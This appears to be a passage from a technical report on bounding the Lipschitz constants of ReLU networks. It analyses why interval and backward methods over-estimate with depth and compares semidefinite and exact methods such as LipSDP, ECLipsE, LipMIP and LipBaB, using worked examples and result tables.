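A backward pass that lets every undecided switch vary freely includes many settings that never occur, which can loosen the bound. In the first small network of this report, two neurons were never on together inside the square, and ignoring this raised the bound from 4 to 5. A deep network has many such restrictions, both within a layer and between layers, since the switches of layer 5 help determine the inputs to layer 6. The backward pass ignores all of them, and each step toward the input adds more. Having more settings does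 not by itself loosen the bound, because the true constant is also a maximum over more settings.

### Forgotten dependence

Intervals lose accuracy even while the pass crosses layers without a single undecided neuron. Take two inputs, six hidden layers of two neurons and one output. The last weights are $(1, 1)$, and the other six weight matrices are all

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

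the matrix that widened the forward intervals earlier. Large biases keep all neurons in layers 1 to 5 on. Applying $W$ twice restores the original vector, so the pre-activations of layer 6 are the two inputs plus constants, and a suitable bias in layer 6 removes the constants. In a square around the origin, both neurons of layer 6 are then undecided. The network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and its true constant in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 2.

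The backward pass starts from $S_6 = (1, 1)$, which the switches of layer 6 turn into $(d_1, d_2)$. Both entries lie in $[0, 1]$. Multiplying by $W$ gives

$$S_5 = \left(\frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt2},\; \frac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

and multiplying again gives $S_4 = (d_1, d_2)$. The same two matrices keep alternating, so $S_2$ and $S_0$ are also $(d_1, d_2)$.

The interval limits for $S_5$ are still exact, $[0, 1.41]$ and $[-0.71, 0.71]$. The error first appears in $S_4$, whose first entry is the sum of the two entries of $S_5$, divided by $\sqrt2$. The intervals allow both entries of $S_5$ to be at their upper limits together, but they can't be, because the first reaches 1.41 only if both neurons are on and the second reaches 0.71 only if the second neuron is off. From then on, each step multiplies the radius of the intervals by $\sqrt2$, while the true ranges only alternate.

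| Matrix | True range of each entry | Interval limits | True norm | Norm from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_6D_6$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ | 2 | 2 |
| $S_4$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[-0.5, 1.5]$ | 2 | 3 |
| $S_2$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[-1.5, 2.5]$ | 2 | 5 |
| $S_0$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[-3.5, 4.5]$ | 2 | 9 |

After six steps, the row-sum norm is 9 instead of 2, an over-estimation factor of 4.5.

Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. Each step rotates the set of possible values and wraps it in a new upright box, which includes corners that the set doesn't reach. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effect for forward intervals and random orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length. One such matrix of size $m \times m$ widens the box around a cube by a factor of about $\sqrt{2m/\pi}$. After $k$ matrices, the smallest upright box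 containing the true set is still wider by only that one factor, but interval propagation has multiplied the width by it $k$ times. For 256 neurons, the factor is about 12.8, so after five matrices the intervals are roughly $12.8^4$, or 27,000, times too wide.

The result also holds for the backward pass wherever all neurons are on, because a backward step there applies the transpose of the weight matrix, and the transpose of a random orthogonal matrix is also a random orthogonal matrix.

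#### Merging the linear layers

Multiplying the weight matrices before taking any limits removes this loss. In the example, the six matrices multiply to the identity, so $S_0 = (d_1, d_2)$, the limits are $[0, 1]$ and the norm is exactly 2. Krukowski and colleagues get the same benefit in the forward direction with affine arithmetic, which stores each quantity as a linear function of shared variables and takes limits only at the end. Shi and colleagues do this in the backward pass with linear substitution.

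RecurJac does not recover the loss in this example. It merges matrices only where the sign of an entry is known, and the second entry of $S_5$ can have either sign. It therefore replaces that entry by its limits, even though the neurons of layer 5 are always on. Both entries of $S_4$ have uncertain signs, and from there RecurJac computes the same thing as plain intervals and also gives 9.

Merging helps less when more layers contain undecided neurons. Suppose the two neurons of layer 3 are also undecided. We can still merge the matrices between layers 6 and 3, and those between layer 3 and the input, but we can't merge the two groups with each other. Taking limits only at layer 3 and at the end gives $[-0.5, 1.5]$ for both entries of $S_0$, and a norm of 3. The linear relaxation of Shi and colleagues keeps part of the dependence across layer 3 and gives $16/7$, or about 2.29, while plain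 intervals still give 9.

The true norm cannot exceed 2, however many neurons are undecided. Neither $W$ nor a switch matrix can increase a vector's Euclidean length, so $S_0$ has length at most $\sqrt2$, the length of $(1, 1)$. The absolute values of a vector's two entries add up to at most $\sqrt2$ times its length, so here they add up to at most 2. This is the Euclidean product bound converted to the $\ell_\infty$ norm. It is exact here, while the bound from the more elaborate interval recursion is 4.5 times too high. Both are valid upper bounds, so a backward pass can compute both at every layer and keep the smaller one.

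### Unknown signs

The sign of an entry of $S_{i-1}$ is known only if the always-on neurons of layer $i$ contribute more than the undecided ones could cancel. This becomes harder with more undecided neurons. If all the neurons in layer $i$ are undecided, the method has to allow for all of them being off, which would make $S_{i-1}$ zero, so the interval for every entry includes zero. The same is true in all earlier layers, because a weighted sum of intervals that contain zero also contains zero. With weights of both signs, nearly all these intervals extend to both sides of zero, so RecurJac has almost no known signs left to use.

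In the extreme case where every neuron in the network is undecided, the width of the limits follows a simple formula. The switches of the last hidden layer turn a weight $w$ into an interval between 0 and $w$, which has width $|w|$. After that, every interval contains zero, so an undecided switch leaves it unchanged, and each weight matrix adds up the widths with absolute weights. The widths for $S_i$ are therefore the entries of

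$$|W_n|\,|W_{n-1}| \cdots |W_{i+1}|.$$

These are the sums of absolute path weights that make up the path norm. The larger of $|L|$ and $|U|$ is always at least half the width $U - L$, so for a single output and the $\ell_\infty$ norm on the input, Fast-Lip's bound is at least half the path norm. In the small network with one hidden layer, for example, the path norm was 7 and the interval bound was 6.

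Once every neuron is undecided, tracking the limits of each entry can therefore give a bound at most two times tighter than the path norm, which needs no ranges. The bound also grows with depth as the path norm does. In the random networks discussed earlier, the path norm grew about elevenfold per layer of 100 neurons, while the true constant barely changed. This is consistent with the report by Zhang and colleagues that Fast-Lip certifies useful distances only for networks with fewer than four layers.

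The linear relaxation loses dependence more gradually. When an entry has limits $-m$ and $m$, both of its lines have slope $1/2$, so substituting these lines at an undecided neuron halves the coefficient and replaces the rest of the dependence with a constant. After three such layers, an eighth of the dependence remains along each path. The constants depend on $m$, which is a bound from an earlier step and may already be too large.

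An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how quickly known signs disappear. They trained MNIST networks with 2 to 10 layers and 20 neurons per hidden layer, using leaky ReLUs, whose slope is 0.3 instead of 0 for negative inputs. For each of 500 images of the digit 1, they used RecurJac to find the largest ball in which at least one entry of the gradient provably keeps its sign. With two layers, the ball could be infinitely large. Its average radius shrank with depth.

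Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the best adversarial examples are harder to find in deep networks. But looser bounds would produce the same curve even if the gradients behaved equally well at every depth, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It does show directly that RecurJac has fewer signs to use in deeper networks.

### Loose ranges at the start of the pass

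The backward pass begins with the switches of the last hidden layer, where the forward pass has accumulated the most error. Suppose a neuron in layer 6 is always on, but its computed range is so wide that it includes zero. The method counts the neuron as undecided, which makes the limits of $S_5$ wider than necessary. This error carries back through every earlier layer and usually grows along the way. The pass uses the accurate ranges of layer 1 only in its final step, when it computes $S_0$.

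The forward version of RecurJac uses the accurate ranges first, but its bounds on $S_0$ were only a little lower, so the order of multiplication explains only a small part of the over-estimation in those tests. For hidden layers, changing the order does not avoid the loose ranges, because $S_i$ contains only the switches of later layers and so never uses the most accurate ranges.

Manino and colleagues also counted the neurons that LiGAR could prove to be always on or always off. Each layer has 256.

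| Radius | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 11 | 53 | 81 | 238 | 162 |
| 0.001 | 23 | 11 | 53 | 76 | 161 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table counts a neuron as fixed only if it is on throughout the balls around all 1,000 images, or off throughout all of them. LiGAR needs one polynomial per neuron that works for every input, so it takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit over all the images. This is why only 23 neurons in layer 1 are fixed at radius 0, even though each image alone determines whether every neuron is on or off. The backward pass runs separately for each image and uses that image's own ranges, so it may still have many decided neurons in layers 3 to 6 at radius 0.01, where the table shows none.

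We can still infer something about individual images from layer 6, where the count drops from 162 to 0. At radius 0, each of those 162 neurons is either on for all 1,000 images or off for all of them. At radius 0.001, each neuron's pooled range includes zero, which is possible only if its range for at least one image includes zero by itself. So letting the pixels change by 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, made each of the 162 neurons undecided for at least one image. The counts for the first three layers did not change.

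That is what we would expect if the forward errors accumulate with depth, but it doesn't prove that they do, because some of these neurons may actually switch inside a ball. The ranges also allow for errors in the polynomials of earlier layers, and LiGAR adjusts the size of those errors separately in each run.

### A constant factor per layer

A simple model combines these effects by assuming that every backward step multiplies the over-estimation factor by the same number $c$. In a network with $n$ layers, the factor for $S_i$ is then

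$$c^{\,n-1-i}.$$

The factor is 1 at the last hidden layer and grows exponentially toward the input. If $c = 2$, a network with six hidden layers has a factor of 32 at layer 1 and 64 at the input. In the worked example, $c$ approaches $\sqrt2$.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves something close to this for random linear networks with independent Gaussian weights. It computes the ratio of the expected true radius of the output to the expected radius from forward intervals. With two weight matrices and 500 neurons between them, the ratio is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. This agrees with the formula of Krukowski and colleagues, which gives 17.8 for that width. With $L$ weight matrices, the ratio is at most the two-matrix ratio raised to the power $\lfloor L/2 \rfloor$. For six matrices and a width of 500, the intervals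 are therefore more than 5,000 times too wide. The paper also extends the two-matrix result to ReLU networks, where the ratio is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt2$.

None of this proves that a trained ReLU network has a constant $c$ above 1. If all the weights are positive, turning on every neuron maximises every entry of every $S_i$ at once. If some input does turn on all the neurons, the intervals lose nothing and $c$ is 1. Training can produce weights anywhere between this case and the random one. Neurons that are always off also reduce the growth, because their columns disappear from the product. The number of undecided neurons differs from layer to layer, so the growth need not be the same at each step. If a method keeps some dependence, its error at one step depends on several previous steps.

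### Deeper networks

The best test of the model comes from small networks for which an exact solver can find the true constant. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues vary the depth of networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer, trained on synthetic data with 16 inputs, using balls of $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.1. The table also includes the three-layer network from their main comparison, and each bound is divided by the exact constant. The exact solver ran out of time for eight layers, so the bounds in that row are divided by the lowest available upper bound, 30.32 from branch and bound, and the true over-estimation factors are at least as large as those shown.

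| Layers | Exact constant | RecurJac | Factor | Linear relaxation | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.42 | 15.45 | 1.002 | 16.00 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 12.13 | 12.38 | 1.02 | 12.28 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 12.32 | 13.95 | 1.13 | 13.24 | 1.07 |
| 8 | at most 30.32 | 195.16 | at least 6.4 | 35.64 | at least 1.2 |

RecurJac's over-estimation grows with depth faster than the constant-factor model predicts, from almost nothing at two layers to more than sixfold at eight. Fitting the model to each network separately gives a $c$ of 1.002 for two layers, 1.01 for three, 1.04 for four and at least 1.30 for eight. This is probably because the forward and backward errors reinforce each other: a deeper network has wider ranges in its last layers and therefore more undecided neurons, so every backward step adds more over-estimation. But there is only one network for each depth, and each was trained separately,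 so the exact pattern may be partly chance.

The linear relaxation's estimate grows much more slowly, as we would expect from forgotten dependence. Its over-estimation at eight layers could still be much larger than 1.2, because the true constant may be well below 30.32.

*LipBaB* (2021) multiplies interval matrices, using $[0, 1]$ for the slope of each undecided neuron, and splits the region into smaller cases to tighten the bound. If a case has no undecided neurons left, its value is exact. In Shi and colleagues' tests, LipBaB found the exact constant for two-layer networks and came within 12% for four-layer networks. For eight layers, its bound after a minute was 963.83, at least 32 times too high, because splitting could not offset the growth of the intervals in that time.

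The tightness of backward estimates depends on the size of the input region as well as on depth. In the three-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, RecurJac's bound was exact to two decimals at a radius of 0.01, but about twice the branch-and-bound value at 0.2. Backward estimates can therefore be loose in a shallow network if the region is large, and tight even in a deep one if the region is small enough.

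#### Larger image networks

Shi and colleagues also compared four-layer and six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes. The two extra layers in the six-layer networks are convolutional. The values are averages over 100 test images.

| Data set and depth | RecurJac's flat lines | Linear relaxation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 79,275 | 18,638 | 4.3 |
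| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 11.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 24,032 | 4,557 | 5.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 714,189 | 25,096 | 28.5 |

The linear relaxation gives a valid upper bound, so the flat lines over-estimate the average constant by at least the ratio in the last column. On both data sets, this ratio rises sharply with two more layers, which supports the view that RecurJac's error compounds with depth.

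The ratio doesn't measure the error of the linear relaxation itself. Adding the two layers increases the relaxation's bound 56-fold on CIFAR-10 and 5.5-fold on TinyImageNet. Part of this increase may be real, because the deeper networks could have steeper slopes, but there are no exact values or lower bounds to separate that part from the relaxation error. The large difference between the data sets shows that depth alone does not determine the growth.

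These experiments compare the input bounds of different networks, while LiGAR compares the layers of one network. The two comparisons are related because the part of a network after layer $i$ is itself a shallower network with input $h_i$. However, its input region is the set of values the earlier layers can produce, rather than a ball, and its pre-activation ranges already include the errors accumulated in those layers. The bounds for a late layer in a deep network can therefore be looser than those for a separate shallow network of the same size.

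### Separating real growth from over-estimation

Manino and colleagues report no exact constants for the balls with positive radius, so a curve that rises toward the first layers may reflect either greater sensitivity of the output to those layers or a looser bound. The true sensitivity can also rise with the radius, since a larger ball contains more linear pieces.

Their radius-0 curve provides a partial answer. For each neuron, LiGAR keeps the largest sensitivity over all 1,000 images, and these values are exact at radius 0. The balls of every larger radius contain the same images, so the true maximum over those balls is at least as high. Dividing a neuron's bound at a larger radius by its radius-0 value therefore gives an upper limit on the over-estimation factor. The bounds must be nearly exact where the curves for different radii nearly coincide, as Manino and colleagues describe for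 the last few layers. A large gap between the curves may come from real growth in the maximum, over-estimation or both.

Sampling more points from each ball would narrow this uncertainty with little computation, because one run of backpropagation at a point gives $S_i$ for every layer. The largest value found for each neuron is a lower bound on its true sensitivity. LiGAR's bounds allow for errors at the ReLUs, so the samples for its setting should include those errors too. If the sampled values rise toward the first layers about as fast as the bounds do, the growth is mostly real. If they stay close to the radius-0 values, over-estimation becomes the more likely explanation, but it isn't certain because random points can miss small steep pieces.

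A search that looks for steep pieces directly would give stronger lower bounds. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) sets up a pair of optimisation problems, one for a lower and one for an upper bound, over the switch settings of the network. To rule out settings that no input produces, it requires

$$\left(g - \tfrac12\right) z \ge 0$$

for each neuron with switch $g$ and pre-activation $z$. If $g$ is 1, this forces $z$ to be at least zero, and if $g$ is 0, it forces $z$ to be at most zero. Only where $z$ is exactly zero may the switch take either value. The constraint restores the link between the switches and the input that the backward pass discards, but the resulting problem is much harder to solve.

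Computing exact values for every layer is realistic only for networks much narrower than LiGAR's, which has 1,536 hidden neurons. Jordan and Dimakis's solver took about a minute on a network with 60 hidden neurons. Six hidden layers of ten neurons would match that size and be deep enough to show the trend. Comparing the exact maximum of $\|S_i\|$ at each layer with the bounds from intervals, RecurJac and linear relaxation would give each method's over-estimation factor at that layer. Repeating the comparison with the true pre-activation ranges in place of the computed ones would show how much of the error comes from the forward pass.

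## Can semidefinite or exact methods avoid the accumulation?

The backward methods lose accuracy because each step discards some of the dependence between layers. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead couples all the layers in one condition and finds the smallest Euclidean Lipschitz bound that can be proved from that condition. Exact methods also account for how the switches depend on the input, but they require much more computation.

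### One inequality per neuron

LipSDP compares two inputs instead of bounding the Jacobian. Let $\Delta z$ be the difference between a neuron's two pre-activations and $\Delta h$ the difference between its two outputs. The slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so $\Delta h$ lies between 0 and $\Delta z$. One quadratic inequality expresses this:

$$\Delta h\,(\Delta h - \Delta z) \le 0.$$

A norm bound uses only $|\Delta h| \le |\Delta z|$ and discards the fact that the two differences have the same sign. Kuang and colleagues show why the sign matters with $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(ax) - \mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$, where $a > b > 0$. If $x$ increases by $\Delta x$, the first term changes by at most $a\,\Delta x$ and the second by at most $b\,\Delta x$, so bounding their sizes separately gives a constant of $a + b$. But neither ReLU can decrease when $x$ increases, so the output changes by between $-b\,\Delta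 x$ and $a\,\Delta x$, and the constant is at most $a$.

LipSDP reaches the same bound by multiplying each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative number, called a multiplier, and adding the results. Here the best multipliers are $2$ and $2a/b$, because

$$a^2\Delta x^2 + 2\,\Delta h_1(\Delta h_1 - a\Delta x) + \tfrac{2a}{b}\,\Delta h_2(\Delta h_2 - b\Delta x) - (\Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2)^2$$
$$=\; (a\Delta x - \Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac ab - 1\right)\Delta h_2^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

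The second and third terms on the first line are never positive, so $(\Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2)^2$ cannot exceed $a^2\Delta x^2$.

For a deep network, let the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_i$ hold the multipliers of hidden layer $i$. LipSDP searches for the multipliers that allow the largest $F$ in

$$\|\Delta h_0\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \Delta h_i^\top \Lambda_i\,(\Delta h_i - W_i\,\Delta h_{i-1}) \;\ge\; F\,\|W_n\,\Delta h_{n-1}\|^2,$$

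where $\Delta h_0 = \Delta x$ and the inequality has to hold for all vectors $\Delta h_0, \dots, \Delta h_{n-1}$. For a real pair of inputs the sum is never positive, so the Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sqrt F$. The difference between the two sides is a quadratic form, and it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the best $F$ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist.

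LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, while LipSDP-Layer, which takes less compute, has one per layer. With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 3 and LipSDP-Layer gives 3.05, compared with a product bound of 5.10. Kuang and colleagues note that rescaling the neurons doesn't change the LipSDP-Neuron bound but can loosen the LipSDP-Layer bound. Other researchers found a counterexample showing that a third variant, LipSDP-Network, is invalid.

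### Splitting the condition by layer

For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, the cost of LipSDP grows as $n^4m^4$. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, reduce this to $nm^4$ by splitting the large condition into one small problem per layer. They start at the input with $M_0 = I$ and compute

$$M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14\,\Lambda_i W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top \Lambda_i.$$

The large condition holds exactly when every matrix $M_i$, up to the last one $M_{n-1}$, has only positive eigenvalues, and so does $M_{n-1} - F\,W_n^\top W_n$. The final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_n M_{n-1}^{-1} W_n^\top$.

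The matrix $M_i$ describes an ellipsoid. If two inputs are at most 1 apart, the difference between their outputs at layer $i$ satisfies $\Delta h_i^\top M_i\,\Delta h_i \le 1$. The ellipsoid is longer in directions where the layer's output can change more. The product bound replaces the ellipsoid with a ball and passes on only its radius.

The earlier diagonal example, with $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$, shows the difference. The product bound is 100, but the true constant is 10. With $\Lambda_1 = \mathrm{diag}(0.02, 2)$, the recursion gives $M_1 = \mathrm{diag}(0.01, 1)$, an ellipsoid with half-axes 10 and 1. The second layer stretches the short axis by a factor of 10 and leaves the long axis unchanged, so both half-axes become 10 and the bound is exactly 10.

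The bound loosens because ECLipsE chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, not because it splits the condition. At each layer, it solves a small semidefinite program for the $\Lambda_i$ that minimises how far $W_{i+1}$ can stretch any vector in the ellipsoid. This choice accounts only for the next layer, and a different one might have suited later layers better. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single multiplier per layer and does not use $W_{i+1}$. A formula then gives the multiplier directly, which reduces the running time to order $nm^3$. In the diagonal example, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of 70.9, which is looser than the 50.5 from LipSDP-Layer.

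ECLipsE runs from the input toward the output, so its intermediate results bound the sensitivity of each layer to the input. To bound $S_i$, it has to start again at layer $i$ with the identity matrix and process the remaining layers, so bounding every $S_i$ takes a separate run for each layer.

#### Accuracy and run time

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output, using a laptop and a 15-minute limit. Each cell gives the bound and the time in seconds.

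| Layers × neurons per layer | Product bound | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.626 | 0.526 (15) | 0.527 (8) | 0.577 (0.02) |
| 20 × 100 | 0.346 | 0.276 (789) | 0.276 (36) | 0.310 (0.07) |
| 50 × 20 | 49.7 | 18.9 (83) | 19.0 (17) | 30.9 (0.006) |
| 50 × 100 | 46.5 | – | 33.3 (102) | 39.5 (0.1) |
| 100 × 100 | 95.3 | – | 57.7 (189) | 74.6 (0.2) |

Where LipSDP-Neuron finished, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% higher. Width remains an obstacle, since on 50-layer networks ECLipsE took 23 minutes with 200 neurons per layer and exceeded a 30-minute limit with 300. ECLipsE-Fast handled 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 16 seconds, but its bound was only 9% below the product.

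These networks are a poor test of how well the methods handle cancellation between layers. A ReLU layer passes on half of each incoming change, plus a remainder at most half as long as that change. With one hidden layer and one output, LipSDP-Layer's bound is therefore at most the average of the product bound and $\|W_2W_1\|$, the Jacobian's norm with every neuron on. For the network with 100 hidden neurons, the product bound is 1.046 and LipSDP-Layer gives 0.965, so $\|W_2W_1\|$ must be at least 0.884, about 85% of the product bound. Independent weights with mean zero would typically give about a fifth or less, since the outputs of $W_1$ span only four of the 100 hidden dimensions. The layers must therefore be strongly aligned, perhaps because the weights do not have mean zero, and with such alignment even the product bound can be fairly accurate.

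The reported bounds for CPLip, another method in the comparison, are almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's in every case. A missing factor of 2 is therefore a more likely explanation for CPLip's large apparent advantage on small networks than better accuracy.

Xu and Sivaranjani also tested MNIST classifiers with three layers and 100 to 400 neurons per hidden layer. They found that all the semidefinite methods gave similar bounds, so they recommend ECLipsE-Fast for shallow networks.

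### A recursion that starts at the output

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treat the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system. They borrow dynamic programming from control theory, which starts at the final step and works backward. Let $V_k(y, y')$ be the squared distance between the network's outputs if layer $k$ produces $y$ in one run and $y'$ in the other. At the last layer this is simply $\|y - y'\|^2$. For the layer before it,

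$$V_{k-1}(u, u') = V_k\big(\ell_k(u),\, \ell_k(u')\big),$$

where $\ell_k$ is the function that layer $k$ computes.

This recursion is exact, but the functions $V_k$ soon become too complicated to store. Pauli and colleagues therefore replace each one with a quadratic upper bound, $(y - y')^\top X_k\,(y - y')$, using one matrix $X_k$ per layer. A small matrix condition at each layer ensures that the bound before the layer is at least as large as the bound after it. A semidefinite program then chooses the matrices that give the smallest bound at the input.

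In the diagonal example, the recursion starts with the identity matrix at the output. Passing back through $W_2$ gives $X_1 = W_2^\top W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$. A diagonal matrix can pass through the ReLU unchanged, because the ReLU can only shrink each neuron's change. Passing back through $W_1$ gives $\mathrm{diag}(100, 100)$, so the bound at the input is again exactly 10.

Each $X_k$ measures the effect on the output, unlike the matrices in ECLipsE, so the square root of its largest eigenvalue bounds the sensitivity matrix of that layer. A single run gives these bounds for every layer. They hold globally, so they remain valid even if a disturbance inside the network pushes a neuron out of its pre-activation range. However, the program minimises only the bound at the input, so the bounds for hidden layers may be looser than those from separate runs.

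The method also covers residual connections, pooling and convolutions. Pauli and colleagues describe a convolution as a small dynamical system that moves across the image, so they don't have to write out its full weight matrix.

### Adding local slope limits

So far, the semidefinite methods allow each slope to take any value between 0 and 1. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, narrow these limits for a Euclidean ball of radius $\delta$ around one input. For each layer $i$, the method:

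1. Computes each neuron's pre-activation at the centre of the ball.
2. Takes the square root of the neuron's diagonal entry in $W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top$. This bounds how fast the neuron's pre-activation can change with the input.
3. Multiplies this number by $\delta$ to get the pre-activation range.
4. Fixes the slope at 1 for an always-on neuron and at 0 for an always-off neuron, and allows 0 to 1 for an undecided one.
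5. Chooses the multipliers under these limits and computes $M_i$ for the next layer.

The ranges account for the ellipsoid's shape. For example, if $M_1 = \mathrm{diag}(0.01, 1)$, a neuron in layer 2 with weights $(0, 1)$ can change by at most $\delta$, but a method that passes on only the largest radius would give a bound of $10\delta$.

If every neuron in a layer is decided, the method merges that layer with the next one, so no dependence is lost there. If only some are decided, their multipliers can grow without limit, which causes numerical difficulty. The method sets these multipliers to a moderate size and checks the solver's answer against the matrix condition. If the check fails, the method falls back on a simpler version. The simplest version uses a closed formula that treats an always-on neuron as undecided unless the whole layer is decided, so it loses some of the local information.

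Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing the slope limits never worsens the best bound obtainable from the full condition. In their experiments, the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre as the ball shrinks.

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ shows how the region's size affects the bound. Around $x = 1$, both neurons are on for any radius below 1, so the method merges the two layers and gets the exact constant, 1. For a radius above 1, both neurons are undecided and the bound jumps to 3. The true constant is still 1, because the two neurons always switch at the same point, $x = 0$.

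### What ignoring the biases costs

For $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 2)$, the global methods give a bound of 3, which is exact because only the first neuron is on between 0 and 1. They would give the same bound if the biases were different. LipSDP subtracts one input's pre-activation from the other's, which cancels the biases, so its bound must hold for every choice of biases.

This loss can grow with the width of the network. In Kuang and colleagues' construction with $d$ neurons of alternating output sign, changing only the biases moves the true constant between 0 and $d/2$. Any method that ignores biases must therefore return at least $d/2$ for every such network. Adding one more neuron with a positive sign makes the over-estimation factor finite, because the true constant is then 1 when all the biases are equal. Other biases can raise it to $d/2 + 1$, so with $d = 100$ the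 bound for the equal-bias network is at least 51 times too high. Kuang and colleagues point out that such losses can occur at every layer and multiply, which makes the bound exponentially loose in deep networks. Losses can therefore still accumulate in semidefinite methods, even though these methods preserve more of the dependence between layers.

Local slope limits use the biases only to decide which neurons might switch. In the extended example, all 101 neurons switch at the same input. They all might switch within any ball that has that input in its interior, so the bound stays at 51 or more however small the ball is. Kuang and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Biertümpfel and co-workers that addresses some of these problems by adding an exponential-time search to semidefinite programming.

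### Exact methods

#### LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis call their exact solver LipMIP. It turns both passes into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables include the pre-activations, the entries of the sensitivity matrices and one switch per neuron, which must be 0 or 1. Linear constraints tie each switch $g$ to its pre-activation $z$. If $z$ has the range $[l, u]$, then

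$$l\,(1 - g) \le z \le u\,g.$$

The backward pass multiplies an entry $s$ of the sensitivity matrix by $g$. If $s$ lies between $L$ and $U$, four linear limits describe the product $y$ exactly:

$$L g \le y \le U g, \qquad s - U(1 - g) \le y \le s - L(1 - g).$$

They force $y = s$ when $g = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $g = 0$. If the solver temporarily allows fractional $g$, they become the McCormick bounds described earlier. The solver then branches on the switches and discards groups of settings that no input can produce or that cannot improve on the best value found so far.

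LipMIP still needs limits for every pre-activation and sensitivity entry before it starts. Loose limits do not affect the final answer, but they can slow the search and raise the bound it returns if it stops early. That bound is always valid but can be poor. In Shi and colleagues' MNIST test, it was more than four times the product bound when time ran out.

LipMIP works for bounded regions and for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, with extensions to some other norms. The largest network it solved in the tests described earlier had 128 hidden neurons, and only for small balls. Since the program contains the entries of every $S_i$, changing its objective to the norm of $S_i$ would give the exact sensitivity to a hidden layer.

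#### LipBaB and ExLipBaB

LipBaB searches through regions of the input space on which the network is affine. It needs only one matrix norm per region, so it works in any $\ell_p$ norm and for both local and global constants. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends it from ReLUs to any continuous piecewise linear activation, including max pooling and GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of neurons.

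The search keeps a list of polyhedra, each with an upper bound on the Jacobian norm inside it. At each step it divides the polyhedron with the largest bound. If no neuron can switch inside one of the new pieces, the exact norm there becomes a lower bound for the whole region. The search then drops any piece whose upper bound is below the best lower bound. Because the method divides the input space, combinations of neuron states that no input produces correspond to empty polyhedra, which the search discards. The branch and bound on undecided slopes described earlier cannot exclude them this way.

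LipBaB starts with a lower bound of zero, whereas ExLipBaB computes its starting lower bound from the Jacobian at a few random inputs, which lets it discard pieces sooner. It can stop at any time with valid upper and lower bounds, for example once the upper bound is within a chosen factor of the lower one. The ratio of the two bounds also limits how far the upper bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, which can't be determined from an upper bound alone.

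The number of regions can still grow exponentially, and LipBaB was far from finished on Shi and colleagues' eight-layer network after a minute. Splittgerber recommends exact computation mainly for benchmarks and for small models whose constant needs computing only once.

### Comparison of the methods

The sizes in the last column come from tests with different computers and time limits.

| Method | Norm | Region | Guaranteed upper bound | Passed between layers | Size reached |
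|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | any | global | yes | one number | AlexNet |
| SeqLip | Euclidean | global | only for narrow layers | one factor per hidden layer | AlexNet, without a guarantee |
| Path norm | $\ell_\infty$ at the input | global | yes | sums of absolute path weights | one forward pass at any size |
| Forward radius (Avant and Morgansen) | Euclidean | local | for changes from the centre | one radius | AlexNet |
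| Fast-Lip, RecurJac | $\ell_p$ | local; RecurJac also global | yes | limits for each Jacobian entry | 10 layers, up to 2,048 neurons each (RecurJac) |
| Linear relaxation (Shi and colleagues) | mainly $\ell_\infty$ | local | yes | linear functions of the entries | six-layer convolutional networks |
| LipSDP-Neuron | Euclidean | global | yes | all layers in one condition | 20 layers of 100 neurons, 13 minutes |
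| ECLipsE | Euclidean | global | yes | a matrix, input to output | 100 layers of 100 neurons, 3 minutes |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Euclidean | global | yes | a matrix, input to output | 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, 16 seconds |
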